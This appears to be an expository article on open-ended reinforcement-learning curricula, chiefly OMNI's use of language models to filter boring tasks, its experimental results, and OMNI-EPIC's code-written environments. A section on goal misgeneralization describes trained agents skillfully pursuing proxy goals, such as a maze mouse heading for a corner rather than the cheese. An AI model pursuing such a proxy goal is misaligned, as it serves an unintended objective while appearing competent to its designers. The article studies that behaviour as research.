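# Using language models' sense of what is interesting to generate endless training tasks

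## Open-ended training and the problem of proxy goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and sometimes receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, to increase the total reward over time. Because the agent isn't told which actions are good, it has to find a reward by chance before it can learn from one, and this can take a very long time when rewards are rare.

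A task is what the designers want the agent to achieve, such as reaching the cheese, collecting wood or opening a door, together with the reward that defines it. A level is one specific layout or starting situation for a task, such as a particular maze with the walls and cheese in place. One task can have millions of levels, and researchers usually generate them with an algorithm. The reason, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), is that agents tend to overfit to the environments they train in and then perform badly in others. A curriculum is the rule that decides which tasks or levels an agent trains on, and when. The simplest curriculum for levels is domain randomization, which draws them at random from a fixed distribution.

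### What open-ended learning aims at

An agent that has mastered a fixed set of tasks has nothing more to learn from them. Samvelyan calls this the "learning wall". Open-ended learning is the attempt to get past it with systems that keep producing new things to learn.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give the idea a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be tasks, designs or successive versions of an agent, and an observer tries to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting the artifact at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

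E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

An observer who stops learning at time t will always meet something harder to predict further on. The system is learnable if more history always helps, so that whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A system that meets both conditions is open-ended for that observer. A television showing pure static is not open-ended, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the static, nothing on the screen is harder to predict than anything else. A television that keeps jumping to arbitrary new channels is not open-ended either, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

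Hughes and colleagues account for interestingness through the choice of ℓ, not as a separate term in these formulas. The interesting parts of an artifact are the features the observer decides are worth predicting, so judgments depend on the observer. In their illustration, a mouse finds a series of aircraft designs new but cannot learn from them, a superintelligent alien understands them but finds nothing new, and only an aerospace engineering student both finds them new and can learn from them. They regard humans as the most important observers for AI research. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) keeps the same two conditions and places many current systems, such as language models with added memory, between static and fully open-ended.

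In practice, novelty is hard to sustain. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent trained in a 3D world. Even with 25 billion possible task variants, they report, novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to limits in the richness of the task space and the size of the agent's network.

### Why somebody has to choose the tasks

Adding more tasks creates another problem, because most of them are useless to the agent at any given moment. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a chain of N tasks, in which an agent that has mastered one task can learn the next but not the one after. If the agent draws tasks at random, only one attempt in N is at the task it can currently learn. The other attempts waste computation and may add noise to the training signal.

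They tested this in the video game Minecraft, where they asked an agent to obtain any of 107 items on command. Many items require others first. For example, making iron tools requires iron, and mining iron requires a stone pickaxe. With tasks drawn uniformly at random, the agent learned to obtain 17 items more than 5% of the time. With their best curriculum, it reached 82. The gap is large, although part of it came from a separate bonus for picking up items the agent had not yet mastered, and each setup was run only once, for 21 days on 32 graphics processors.

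Impossible tasks are easier to detect than trivial variations, because the agent never succeeds at them. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that could spend forever rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations, each of which it can learn.

To study this, they built a set of tasks in Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. The set included 15 tasks that they counted as interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe, and 90 "boring" ones that only changed a number, such as collecting anywhere from two to ten pieces of wood. They added 1,023 tasks at which the agent always fails. An agent trained on tasks drawn uniformly from the whole set learned four of them, meaning it succeeded at each at least 20% of the time.

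### Earlier formulas and how they fail

Long before language models, researchers tried to write formulas for what makes something worth trying. The formulas variously score behaviours, observations, tasks or levels, but each turns interest into a number that a computer can maximize.

Novelty search scores a behaviour by its distance from earlier ones. The score is the average distance to the k most similar behaviours seen so far,

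ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of x, and an archive of past behaviours keeps the search from going round in circles. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used it to evolve controllers for a simulated robot in a maze full of dead ends, counting two behaviours as different if the robot finished in different places. Rewarding closeness to the exit solved the hard maze in 3 runs out of 40, because the dead ends lay temptingly near the exit. Novelty search solved it in 39. Then they took away two walls, so that the robot could wander off into empty space, and novelty search succeeded in 5 runs out of 100. Outside the maze every new stopping place earns a high score, and none of them requires the robot to learn anything about walls. (Rewarding closeness did no better, with 2 out of 100.)

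Curiosity, in its technical sense, rewards an agent for being wrong about what happens next. The agent trains a model f to predict the consequences of its own actions, and its reward is the size of the error,

rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²,

where xₜ is the observation at time t, aₜ the action, and φ a network that condenses the next observation into a set of features. Errors are large in places the agent hardly knows, so the reward pushes it to explore. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, found that this works surprisingly well. One version of their agent scored more than a randomly acting one in 75% of Atari games without ever training on the score.

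They also built a case where curiosity works poorly. In a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the end, agents without curiosity never found the goal, while curious ones typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some runs eventually reached the goal. No amount of practice makes a random channel predictable, so the agent keeps earning curiosity rewards for changing the channel. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's first work on curiosity in 1991. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that rewarding raw prediction error still fails completely in the presence of noise.

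A third formula compares the agent with the best it could have done. Regret is the gap between the best return possible in a level and the return the agent gets, where the return is the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ).

Here θ is the level, π is the agent's policy, and π* is the best policy for that level. A curriculum that picks high-regret levels skips levels the agent has mastered, where the gap is small, and impossible levels, where even the best policy gets nothing.

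In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show how training on the tasks with the highest regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own, can fail. Their example includes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but need opposite turns, with a reward of 1 for the right turn and −1 for the wrong one. The agent can only guess, so its return averages zero and its regret stays at 1. Ordinary mazes give a reward of 0.9 for success and 0 for failure, so their regret can never exceed 0.9. A curriculum that strictly maximizes regret therefore ends up alternating between the two T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and neglects mazes the agent could still learn to solve. The best possible return is also usually unknown, and Samvelyan warns that errors in estimating it can steer training towards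 tasks where the agent does badly only by chance.

Curiosity and regret both reward a gap even when training can't close it. Learning progress avoids this problem by measuring change in the agent's success rate. For each task, Kanitscheider and colleagues keep a fast-moving average of that rate and a slower one. Learning progress is the difference between the two, and the agent practices more on tasks where it is large. A drop in success counts as much as a rise, so the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting.

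They use jungle wood in Minecraft to show why the success rate alone is not enough. An agent that starts in a jungle 20% of the time can collect it at most 20% of the time, however skilled it becomes. A curriculum that favours tasks of medium difficulty would therefore keep assigning this task forever, but learning progress on it falls to zero once the agent has mastered it.

Learning progress is the strongest of these formulas for choosing tasks, but it still doesn't screen out near-repeats of the same task. In the Crafter experiment, it raised the number of learned tasks from 4 to 55, but only 9 of the 15 interesting tasks were among them. The agent could make real progress on collecting seven pieces of wood, so the curriculum spent practice on it. Zhang and colleagues added the near-repeats deliberately, so the result is little evidence of how common they are elsewhere. It does show that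 a measure of learnability cannot distinguish them from other tasks the agent can learn.

Zhang and colleagues connect such failures to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. They think hand-written definitions of interest will keep failing in this way, and that the alternative is to use judgment.

Woolley and Stanley (2012) provide some precedent for that in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*. A person looked at robots' behaviours in a maze and picked the promising ones, with automated search running in between. This solved the mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone. Some of the speedup may have come from the mixture of methods, since the person could also switch on a search aimed directly at the goal. People also tire, so typical sessions of this kind last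 10 to 20 generations, far too few for a system meant to run without end.

A foundation model, a large model trained on broad human-made data, can be queried indefinitely. OMNI, short for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness", uses a language model to pick the interesting tasks from the learnable ones and spends very little training on the rest. The argument for trusting the model's choices is that people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing will have learned those notions. Hughes and colleagues repeat this claim but cite the OMNI paper for it, so their paper is not separate evidence.

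### The mouse and the cheese

The choice of training situations affects both how much an agent learns and which goal it ends up pursuing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) illustrates this with a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The mouse gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the cheese, and in training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" therefore lead to almost the same behaviour in training. The second is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that matches the true one in training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere.

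In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a proxy goal there. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse still navigated skillfully to the corner. The same would happen if the cheese were elsewhere in one training maze out of a thousand, because a mouse that always ran to the corner would miss at most one piece of cheese per thousand mazes, and training would do little to correct it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially worse than incompetence, since an incompetent agent causes accidents while a capable one can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

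Langosco and colleagues expect agents to settle on the proxy often, though this isn't inevitable. A proxy may depend on simpler features than the true goal does (a corner is always in the same place), or it may give more frequent feedback. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

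The usual remedy is to vary the training. If the cheese moves around enough, the mouse can't reliably succeed by running to the corner and has to learn to seek the cheese. This requires distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the proxy goal does worse on the true goal. Other variety does not help, at least against this proxy. Langosco and colleagues used mazes with different walls every time, which taught the mouse to navigate well, but the cheese was always in the same corner, so the mouse could still succeed by going there. They conclude that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

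Finding the right sort of level is easy in this example only because we already know the proxy. In a richer environment, many features correlate with the reward, and nobody has a list of them. Langosco and colleagues trained agents that followed a direction, a location or a colour, and one that hoarded keys when its reward came from opening chests. Each proxy requires a different change to the training levels. For example, moving the cheese doesn't correct a mouse that has learned to look for yellow things. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore don't assume that designers know the proxy in advance. They do assume that designers can train agents on levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal once they have found them, and that the reward in those levels is correct.

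A foundation model that judges whether a task is interestingly new might find variation that no designer thought of. But most people would call moving the cheese to a different square of the same maze a repeat, much like rearranging silverware, because the instruction and the reward stay the same. For a mouse being trained in that maze, it may be the one change that stops it from learning to go to a particular square instead of to the cheese. It is unclear whether a sense of interest learned from human text would pick out changes that prevent such proxy goals, or only changes that people find novel.

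## How OMNI chooses what an agent practises next

In its basic form, OMNI doesn't invent tasks. It starts from a list of tasks written out in words and decides how often the agent practises each of them. Every task gets a weight, and the probability of drawing a task is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The weight is a product:

weight = (weight from learning progress) × (1 if the task is interesting, 0.001 if it is boring).

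OMNI calculates a task's progress weight from the agent's record of successes and failures, then multiplies it by a weight based on whether a language model judges the task interesting. The agent therefore practises a task often only if it is making progress on the task and the task is also interesting. It rarely practises an interesting task that it never completes, or an easy variation on something it already knows.

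### Measuring learning progress

Zhang and colleagues build on the Minecraft curriculum of Kanitscheider and colleagues, which compares a fast-moving average of the agent's success rate with a slower one. They add a correction for luck. An agent that acts at random will sometimes complete an easy task, so they measure the success rate r of a random policy on each task and rescale the trained agent's success rate p to

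p′ = (p − r) / (1 − r).

p′ is 0 for an agent that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. If random actions complete a task 20% of the time and the agent completes it 60% of the time, p′ is 0.5.

OMNI then updates the two averages:

p_fast ← 0.1 p′ + 0.9 p_fast

p_slow ← 0.1 p_fast + 0.9 p_slow

At each update, the fast average moves a tenth of the way towards the latest measurement, and the slow average moves a tenth of the way towards the fast one. When the agent improves, the fast average rises first and a gap opens between them. If success on a task jumped from 0 to 100% and stayed there, the gap would widen to about 0.35 after nine or ten updates and shrink to less than 0.03 after fifty, by which time the agent would have nothing more to learn from the task.

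It would be simpler to subtract last week's success rate from this week's, but success rates are noisy. Kanitscheider and colleagues work out what this costs. If the curriculum estimates the slope of the success curve from n attempts at each of two moments, Δt apart, the expected squared error is approximately

2σ² / (nΔt²) + ¼ μ″² Δt²,

where σ² is the variance of a single attempt and μ″ measures how sharply the true success curve bends. The noise term shrinks as the two moments move apart. The other term grows, because a straight line between distant moments misses recent changes in the curve. The error is smallest at Δt = (8σ²/(nμ″²))^¼, so a curriculum that measures success more accurately can afford to look at a shorter stretch of training. Moving averages draw on the whole history instead of two moments, which steadies the estimate, though the constant of 0.1 still sets a compromise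 between noise and delay.

Before it compares the averages, OMNI passes each of them through a function that stretches differences between low success rates:

f(p) = (1 − q)p / (p + q(1 − 2p)), with q = 0.1.

Learning progress is then

LP = |f(p_fast) − f(p_slow)|.

The function leaves 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, but it maps 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9. Learning progress is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 when the slow average is 0.1 and the fast one is 0.2, but only 0.015 when they are 0.8 and 0.9. The same ten-point improvement therefore counts about thirteen times as much for a task the agent can barely do as for one it usually completes. Kanitscheider and colleagues chose this function because they cared more about the agent learning many tasks than about making it reliable at a few. Hard tasks also yield few successes to learn from, so they need more attempts.

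The function also speeds up the response. In the example of the sudden jump from 0 to 100%, the stretched gap peaks at 0.47 after only two updates. The function also makes the correction for luck more important. If random actions complete a task 20% of the time and the averages before the correction are 20% and 30%, the change would count for 0.10 without the correction. With it, the averages become 0 and 12.5% and the change counts for 0.56, because OMNI treats it as the start of learning.

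Taking the absolute value makes a loss of skill count as much as a gain. Kanitscheider and colleagues also tried a version that counted only gains, and the agent went through cycles of forgetting. When it improved at a surface item such as saplings, the curriculum sent it to the surface more often, where it improved at other surface items too. Its underground skills decayed, and the curriculum did not respond until they happened to start improving again, some 1,000 to 2,000 training steps later. The agent still discovered 79 items with this version, compared with 82 when losses also counted. Uniform sampling with the same exploration bonus reached about 70, so learning progress added roughly a dozen items in Minecraft.

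The last step turns each task's learning progress into a weight that determines how often the agent practises it. The curriculum subtracts the mean learning progress over all tasks, divides by the standard deviation, and feeds the result into an S-shaped curve. Kanitscheider and colleagues centre this curve on the 90% quantile of a normal distribution, so a task needs progress about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean to get half of the maximum weight. They aimed to put about 90% of the practice on the 20% of tasks with the most progress. The curve flattens at the top, which prevents one or two tasks from taking all of the training while the agent forgets the rest.

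The emphasis on low success rates also draws the curriculum towards near-repeats. An agent that has just learned to pick up one piece of wood will soon succeed occasionally at collecting four. Its success rate on that task is climbing from near zero, which is the kind of change f magnifies the most. When collecting four pieces becomes routine, the success rate for five or six begins to climb.

### Sorting tasks into interesting and boring

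In the Crafter experiment, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, to judge which tasks were interesting. They gave it a few-shot prompt, which is one that contains worked examples for the model to imitate. The examples list what the agent has already learned and mark other tasks as interesting or not. In one, "collect 2 wood" is marked False (not interesting) once the agent has learned "collect wood".

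Whether a task is boring depends on what the agent can already do, so OMNI works through the list starting from the agent's best task. Suppose that the success rates are 90% for collecting wood, 70% for collecting three pieces, 40% for placing a table, 20% for collecting five pieces and 5% for making a wooden pickaxe. OMNI labels "collect wood" interesting and prompts the language model to identify which other tasks are uninteresting for an agent that is good at this one. The model should pick collecting three pieces and collecting five pieces, which are then labelled boring and removed from the list. The best remaining task is placing a table, so OMNI labels it interesting and prompts the model again. It then does the same for the pickaxe.

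Starting from the task with the highest success rate determines which of several similar tasks is kept. An agent that can collect three pieces of wood can always collect one, so the simplest version will normally have the highest success rate, and the model will judge the harder versions against it. The sorting also depends on the agent's current success rates, so it can change during training.

A boring task keeps a thousandth of its progress weight. In Crafter, with 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones, the effect is large. If all 105 showed equal progress, a curriculum based on learning progress alone would spend 15/105 of its practice on the interesting ones, or 14%. OMNI would spend

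15 / (15 + 90 × 0.001) = 99.4%.

All 90 boring tasks together would get about one draw in 168. A boring task would need a progress weight a thousand times larger than an interesting task's to get as much practice. The agent will therefore almost never practise a task wrongly judged boring until that judgement changes, even if it is making progress on the task. Wrongly judging a task interesting does much less harm, because the task still has to show learning progress to be practised often.

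The judge receives only the wording of the tasks and an indication of which ones the agent does well, with no observations of the world in which the agent acts. Because its judgments depend on text alone, Zhang and colleagues were able to store GPT-3's answers in files alongside their training code and look them up during training.

It also means that the judge cannot choose levels. Crafter creates a new landscape for every episode, and OMNI only chooses what the agent should try to do in it. Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024) compared curriculum methods across four games in *Syllabus*, a software library of such methods, but tested OMNI only in Crafter. In the other games their curricula chose between numbered levels or maps, and a language model cannot judge from a number whether a level is interesting. They also saw no obvious way to describe an arbitrary starting situation to the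 model. In the maze with the cheese, OMNI would have only one task to choose, "reach the cheese", and could not control where the cheese is placed.

### Crafter with boring tasks mixed in

Crafter's tasks form a technology tree in which, for example, the agent must collect wood before it can place a table, and place a table before it can make a pickaxe. The agent receives a small image of the nine-by-nine squares around it in a 64-by-64 world, and an encoding of its current task's wording. It earns a reward of 1 for completing that task. Zhang and colleagues removed hunger and enemies, which left 15 of the game's 22 original tasks, and they used these 15 as the interesting tasks.

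They ran each curriculum ten times, for 100 million steps per run. The table gives the median number of tasks learned, along with results from two other environments.

| | Crafter | BabyAI | AI2-THOR kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 105 possible, 1,023 impossible | 1,364 | unlimited |
| Success rate that counts as learned | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Uniform sampling | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress alone | 55 | 4 | 2 |
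| OMNI | 82 | 8 | 13 |

The comparison with uniform sampling is not very informative, because 91% of the 1,128 tasks in Crafter were impossible by design. An agent with a uniform curriculum spent nine tenths of its training on these tasks, a problem that learning progress alone already avoids. The judge of interest accounts for the increase from 55 tasks with learning progress alone to 82 with OMNI. This difference was consistent across runs, with 95% confidence intervals of 54 to 56 for learning progress and 80 to 87 for OMNI.

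OMNI's agents learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, against 9 for learning progress alone, and their average success rate on those 15 rose from 52% to 78%. They also learned more of the boring tasks, even though OMNI hardly ever assigned them. Subtracting the medians gives roughly 68 boring tasks for OMNI and 46 for learning progress. This is plausible because higher tasks in the game's tree often require the agent to repeat lower ones. An agent that practises making tools also practises gathering several pieces of wood or stone, and one that learns to mine iron has most of what it needs for every task that requires more iron.

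This by-product strengthens the case for the method. OMNI's agents did better across the whole list of 105 tasks, so the result doesn't depend on agreeing that the repeats are boring. But the size of the gain depends on how many repeats the list contains, and Zhang and colleagues decided in advance how many there were and which tasks counted as boring.

Sullivan and colleagues rewrote both curricula from scratch and swapped them into the original Crafter training code. Success rates matched those of the first implementation throughout training. This is good evidence that the published algorithm produces the reported results, but only weak evidence about other agents or games, because only the curriculum code changed.

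Further experiments by Sullivan and colleagues suggest that an interest filter that improves one curriculum won't necessarily improve a better one. They tried a simpler measure of what an agent can learn, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate on a task. It is largest at 50% and falls to zero for tasks the agent always or never completes. For the jungle wood in Minecraft, it would stay at 0.16 once the agent reached the 20% ceiling. In Crafter, however, this measure did significantly better than learning progress. Sullivan and colleagues then added OMNI's interest filter to it and report that the combination did not work well, but they leave the reason open.

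They also suspect that Crafter makes curricula in general look more effective than they would elsewhere. Completing one task there gives the agent exactly what it needs to attempt the next, and few other problems are structured this way. In NetHack and Neural MMO, two much more complicated games, none of the automatic curricula they tested did better in the end than choosing levels at random. They did not test OMNI in these games because it had no written tasks to choose from.

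### How much judgment Crafter required

To check GPT-3's judgments of which tasks are interesting, Zhang and colleagues hand-built an oracle that applies their own classification of the tasks. Agents trained with GPT-3 did almost as well as agents trained with the oracle, which the researchers take as a sign that GPT-3 is very good at identifying interesting tasks.

The Crafter result is poor evidence that GPT-3 absorbed a broad human sense of what is interesting. The oracle and the list of boring tasks both treat a task as boring if only the number has changed, and the prompt gives GPT-3 an example of this. A model with no notion of interest would also come close to the oracle if it could follow the pattern "same task, different number". The result does show that filtering out numerical repeats helps an agent learn, and that GPT-3 can do the filtering when it has seen an example.

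One test in the OMNI paper's appendices uses sentence embeddings as a control. An embedding turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, so a program can measure how far apart two task descriptions are without asking for any judgment. "Collect 3 wood" would be very close to "collect wood", and a distance threshold might catch it as a near-duplicate. The threshold would have to be well placed, though, because some of the interesting tasks also resemble each other. Making a wooden sword and making a stone sword differ by one word, yet both are among the 15 interesting tasks.

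Zhang and colleagues' code also includes a version of Crafter with compound tasks, which join simpler ones, alongside the numerical repeats, and another version with synonyms. Both can run with uniform sampling, learning progress, OMNI and the oracle. Compound tasks are harder to judge than numerical repeats because no single word in the description shows whether they are interesting. The 15 interesting tasks alone can form 105 pairs, and an agent that has mastered both halves of a pair may have nothing left to learn from doing them in one episode. "Collect wood and place a table", for example, describes a sequence the agent has to go through anyway, but other pairs might force it to plan a route or save materials.

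By marking "collect 2 wood" as uninteresting, the examples in the prompt also bring back a small hand-written definition of interest, which the language model was meant to replace. This may be harmless, and the model can presumably generalize from the example in ways that a formula can't. But finding out what the model itself considers interesting would require an experiment without such examples in the prompt.

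### A larger set of tasks in BabyAI

BabyAI is a grid world in which an agent follows instructions in simple English. Zhang and colleagues used a version with four small rooms, some behind locked doors, containing keys, balls and boxes in six colours. There are four kinds of instruction: go to an object, pick one up, open a door, or put one object next to another. Each task is a sequence of one to five instructions, which gives 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 tasks.

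The curricula ranked in the same order as in Crafter. After 100 million steps, agents had learned a median of eight tasks with OMNI, four with learning progress and one with uniform sampling. The differences are statistically significant, but all three results are poor. Eight tasks are only 0.6% of the set, and the average success rate over all tasks was 0.75% with OMNI, 0.59% with learning progress and 0.47% with uniform sampling. Three quarters of the tasks are sequences of five instructions, and an agent has little chance of finding such a sequence when it gets a reward only at the end.

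Zhang and colleagues treat "go to a blue ball" and "go to a red key" as one task in the curriculum, "go to an object". The environment picks the object, the room layout and the positions at random for each episode. Neither the judge nor the learning-progress measure distinguishes between levels of the same task, so if an agent fell into the habit of going to the closest object, the levels that could correct it would have to come from the environment's random choices.

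### Tasks proposed by GPT-4

In their last main experiment, Zhang and colleagues dropped the fixed list of tasks and had GPT-4 propose new ones in AI2-THOR, a simulated 3D kitchen with appliances, food and utensils. The agent sees the room from its own viewpoint and has 13 actions, such as moving ahead, picking up, opening or slicing objects, and filling them with liquid.

The prompt lists the tasks the agent does well (those it completes more than 60% of the time) and the tasks it can't do yet. It includes an instruction to suggest new tasks that are both learnable and interesting, but no worked examples. GPT-4 returns each task as a description together with code that defines completion as a sequence of states the kitchen must pass through. For "pick up an apple, then put it down", the apple must first be in the agent's hand and later out of it. The task is added to a growing set, and the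 learning-progress curriculum determines how often the agent practises each task in it.

In Crafter, GPT-3 sorts existing tasks, and those it rejects have their weights multiplied by 0.001, so they keep a small chance of being drawn. GPT-4 instead proposes the tasks. Any task it doesn't propose never enters training, and the omission isn't recorded.

After a million steps, OMNI's agents had learned a median of 13 tasks, with a confidence interval of 11 to 17. Agents that used learning progress on a set of randomly generated tasks learned two, and those that drew tasks uniformly from the whole space learned none. Random sequences of kitchen states are mostly too hard, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so the baselines had little to learn from. GPT-4's tasks were probably easier, and no comparison separates the effect of easier tasks from the effect of interesting ones. Asking GPT-4 for learnable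 tasks without mentioning interest would be an informative control.

Nobody can test an agent on an infinite number of tasks, so Zhang and colleagues tested only on tasks that had come up during training. Their count measures how productive the curriculum is, not whether the agents could handle kitchen tasks that were never proposed. The researchers also simplified the actions. When an action needs an object, the simulator automatically picks the one the task mentions, provided it is visible and the task calls for that action on it. An agent can therefore get the right object without having learned to distinguish it from nearby objects.

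OpenAI withdrew its GPT-3 models on January 4, 2024, and *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's developer forum, reports that two GPT-4 preview versions went offline in March 2026. Researchers can still rerun the Crafter training with the stored judgments, but they can't use the original GPT-3 to judge a new task. The algorithm works with any language model, but its published results come from judges released in 2020 and 2023, so a mistake by one of them is weak evidence that a current model would make it too.

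### When a repeat is a stepping stone

OMNI selects tasks based on whether they are worth learning given what the agent already knows, not on how learning them would affect other tasks. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) consider this a gap in OMNI and similar methods. They divide the value of practising a task a little longer into three parts: the progress on that task, the immediate progress it causes on other tasks, and whatever it makes easier to learn later. Learning progress estimates only the first. It is the best guide only if all tasks matter equally, practising one has no immediate effect on the others, and no task prepares the agent for another. The last two assumptions are usually false, which is why curricula exist.

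Pappalardo and colleagues also consult a language model, but with a different question. Before training starts, it estimates for pairs of tasks how much learning one would help with the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. These estimates form a network of connections C(s, u) from one task s to another task u. The "downstream potential" of a task m adds up what it could contribute to every unsolved task t that it leads to:

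D(m) = Σₜ w(t) · max [κ^|path| · Π C(s, u)].

Here w(t) is the importance of task t, the maximum is over paths from m to t, the product is over the connections along a path, and κ is a number up to 1 that discounts longer paths. Suppose the only goal that matters is to hold 64 pieces of wood. Collecting 16 helps with collecting 32, and collecting 32 helps with collecting 64, both with strength 0.8. If κ is 0.9, collecting 16 pieces has a potential of 0.9² × 0.8² = 0.52. The curriculum multiplies a task's learning progress by the sum of its importance and a share of its potential.

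Pappalardo and colleagues' method therefore treats a change in number very differently from OMNI. Once an agent can collect wood, OMNI's prompt steers the judge towards labelling "collect 32 pieces" a repeat, which leaves the task with a thousandth of its weight. Pappalardo and colleagues give the same task extra weight if it leads towards something else.

The method was tested in Craftax, a larger relative of Crafter, with 256 goals described in words. In each of four experiments, one goal was the target and the other 255 were available for practice. After about 1.5 billion steps, agents trained with the full method collected 64 pieces of wood 17% of the time, placed a furnace 79% of the time and reached the dungeon 44% of the time. With learning progress alone, the rates were 0%, 0% and 2%. On the fourth goal, defeating a skeleton, the two methods reached about the same success rate, but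 the full method got there sooner. Agents that practised only the target had a success rate of zero on all four goals.

In the most successful run on the wood goal, the curriculum spent much of its time on smaller amounts of wood while the success rate at 64 was still zero. It moved towards 64 as the agent became reliable at the smaller amounts. These smaller tasks were the kind of numerical variation that Zhang and colleagues had labelled boring.

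The full method also used the language model to estimate when the agent was ready to try a task it had never completed. Adding this estimate made some successes come earlier and others later, so most of the gain came from downstream potential. It is less clear how accurate the language model's network has to be. When Pappalardo and colleagues randomly swapped the network's task labels, some of the benefit remained, but in the successful runs on the dungeon and the furnace, the scrambled network still happened to favour a useful prerequisite. Results also varied widely across the five runs of each setup.

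The advantage was smaller when all 256 goals counted equally. An agent limited to basic actions learned slightly faster at first but ended up level with learning progress alone. An agent that could call on its learned behaviours as subroutines still had an advantage at the end, with an average success rate of 31.3% against 25.5% for learning progress alone. The value of a stepping stone therefore depends on whether the agent can reuse what it learned there.

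This comparison doesn't show directly that OMNI's filter would have blocked the route to 64 pieces, because none of its curricula included the filter. Its results are also compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose repeats in Crafter went no higher than ten. Agents learned most of those repeats with hardly any direct practice, so calling them boring did no harm at that scale. By contrast, agents failed to reach 64 pieces without practising the amounts in between. In both cases, a judge that reads only the task descriptions has just a change of number to go on, but whether that change matters depends on the agent and its environment.

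## How OMNI-EPIC writes new training environments

In OMNI's kitchen experiment, GPT-4 could propose its own tasks, but only with the appliances, food and utensils already in the simulator. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has language models write the environment as well. EPIC stands for "Environments Programmed in Code". For each new task, a model writes a program that builds the simulated world, calculates the reward and determines when an attempt ends.

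In each cycle, OMNI-EPIC looks up some earlier tasks, proposes a new one in words, turns it into code, checks whether it is interesting, trains a simulated robot on it and stores the outcome in a task archive.

### A space that contains any learnable task

The goal of generating any possible training environment predates the language models that made it practical. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, discussed POET, an algorithm that invents obstacle courses and trains walking robots on them. POET describes each course by a few numbers, such as the width of the gaps and the height of the tree stumps, so it can never produce a door, a tire swing or a game of chess. Clune, who later co-wrote the OMNI-EPIC paper, proposed the name "Darwin Complete" for a way of describing environments that can express any possible learning environment. The name is modeled on "Turing complete", which describes programming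 languages that can express any computation.

This freedom makes searching harder, and Clune warned that the space might be too large. He suggested keeping all environments inside a physics simulator, which would also make the skills agents learn more likely to be relevant to our world. He left open how to restrict the generator to environments that people find interesting or that help with real problems. His most promising idea was to reward an environment if it is neither too easy nor too hard for agents, and if agents trained in other environments learn it faster than agents starting from scratch. This test depends on how agents perform, whereas OMNI-EPIC uses a language model's judgment.

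One of Clune's own examples suggests some caution about relying on human taste. He and his colleagues trained one neural network to generate practice images for another that was learning to recognize handwritten digits. The images looked nothing like digits to people, yet the second network learned from them four times faster than from real ones. A person choosing practice images would probably have thrown them out. The experiment had a fixed goal and involved images, not tasks, but it shows that training material can be very useful to a learner even if it makes no sense to a person.

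OMNI-EPIC writes its environments in Python, which is Turing complete, so in principle it could create anything a computer can simulate. But so far, all its programs run in one physics simulator, PyBullet. Faldor and colleagues therefore don't consider the current system Darwin Complete. They suggest that a future version could install other simulators or write new ones.

### From the archive to a proposal

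The archive starts with three tasks the researchers described in words: crossing a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps, climbing ten stairs, and kicking a ball into a goal. Each entry has a description and the matching code. The archive keeps both the tasks the robot learned and those it failed to learn.

To prepare a proposal, OMNI-EPIC draws one archived task at random and looks for others like it. It does this by comparing embeddings of each task's description and code. The similarity of two tasks with embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

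sim(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

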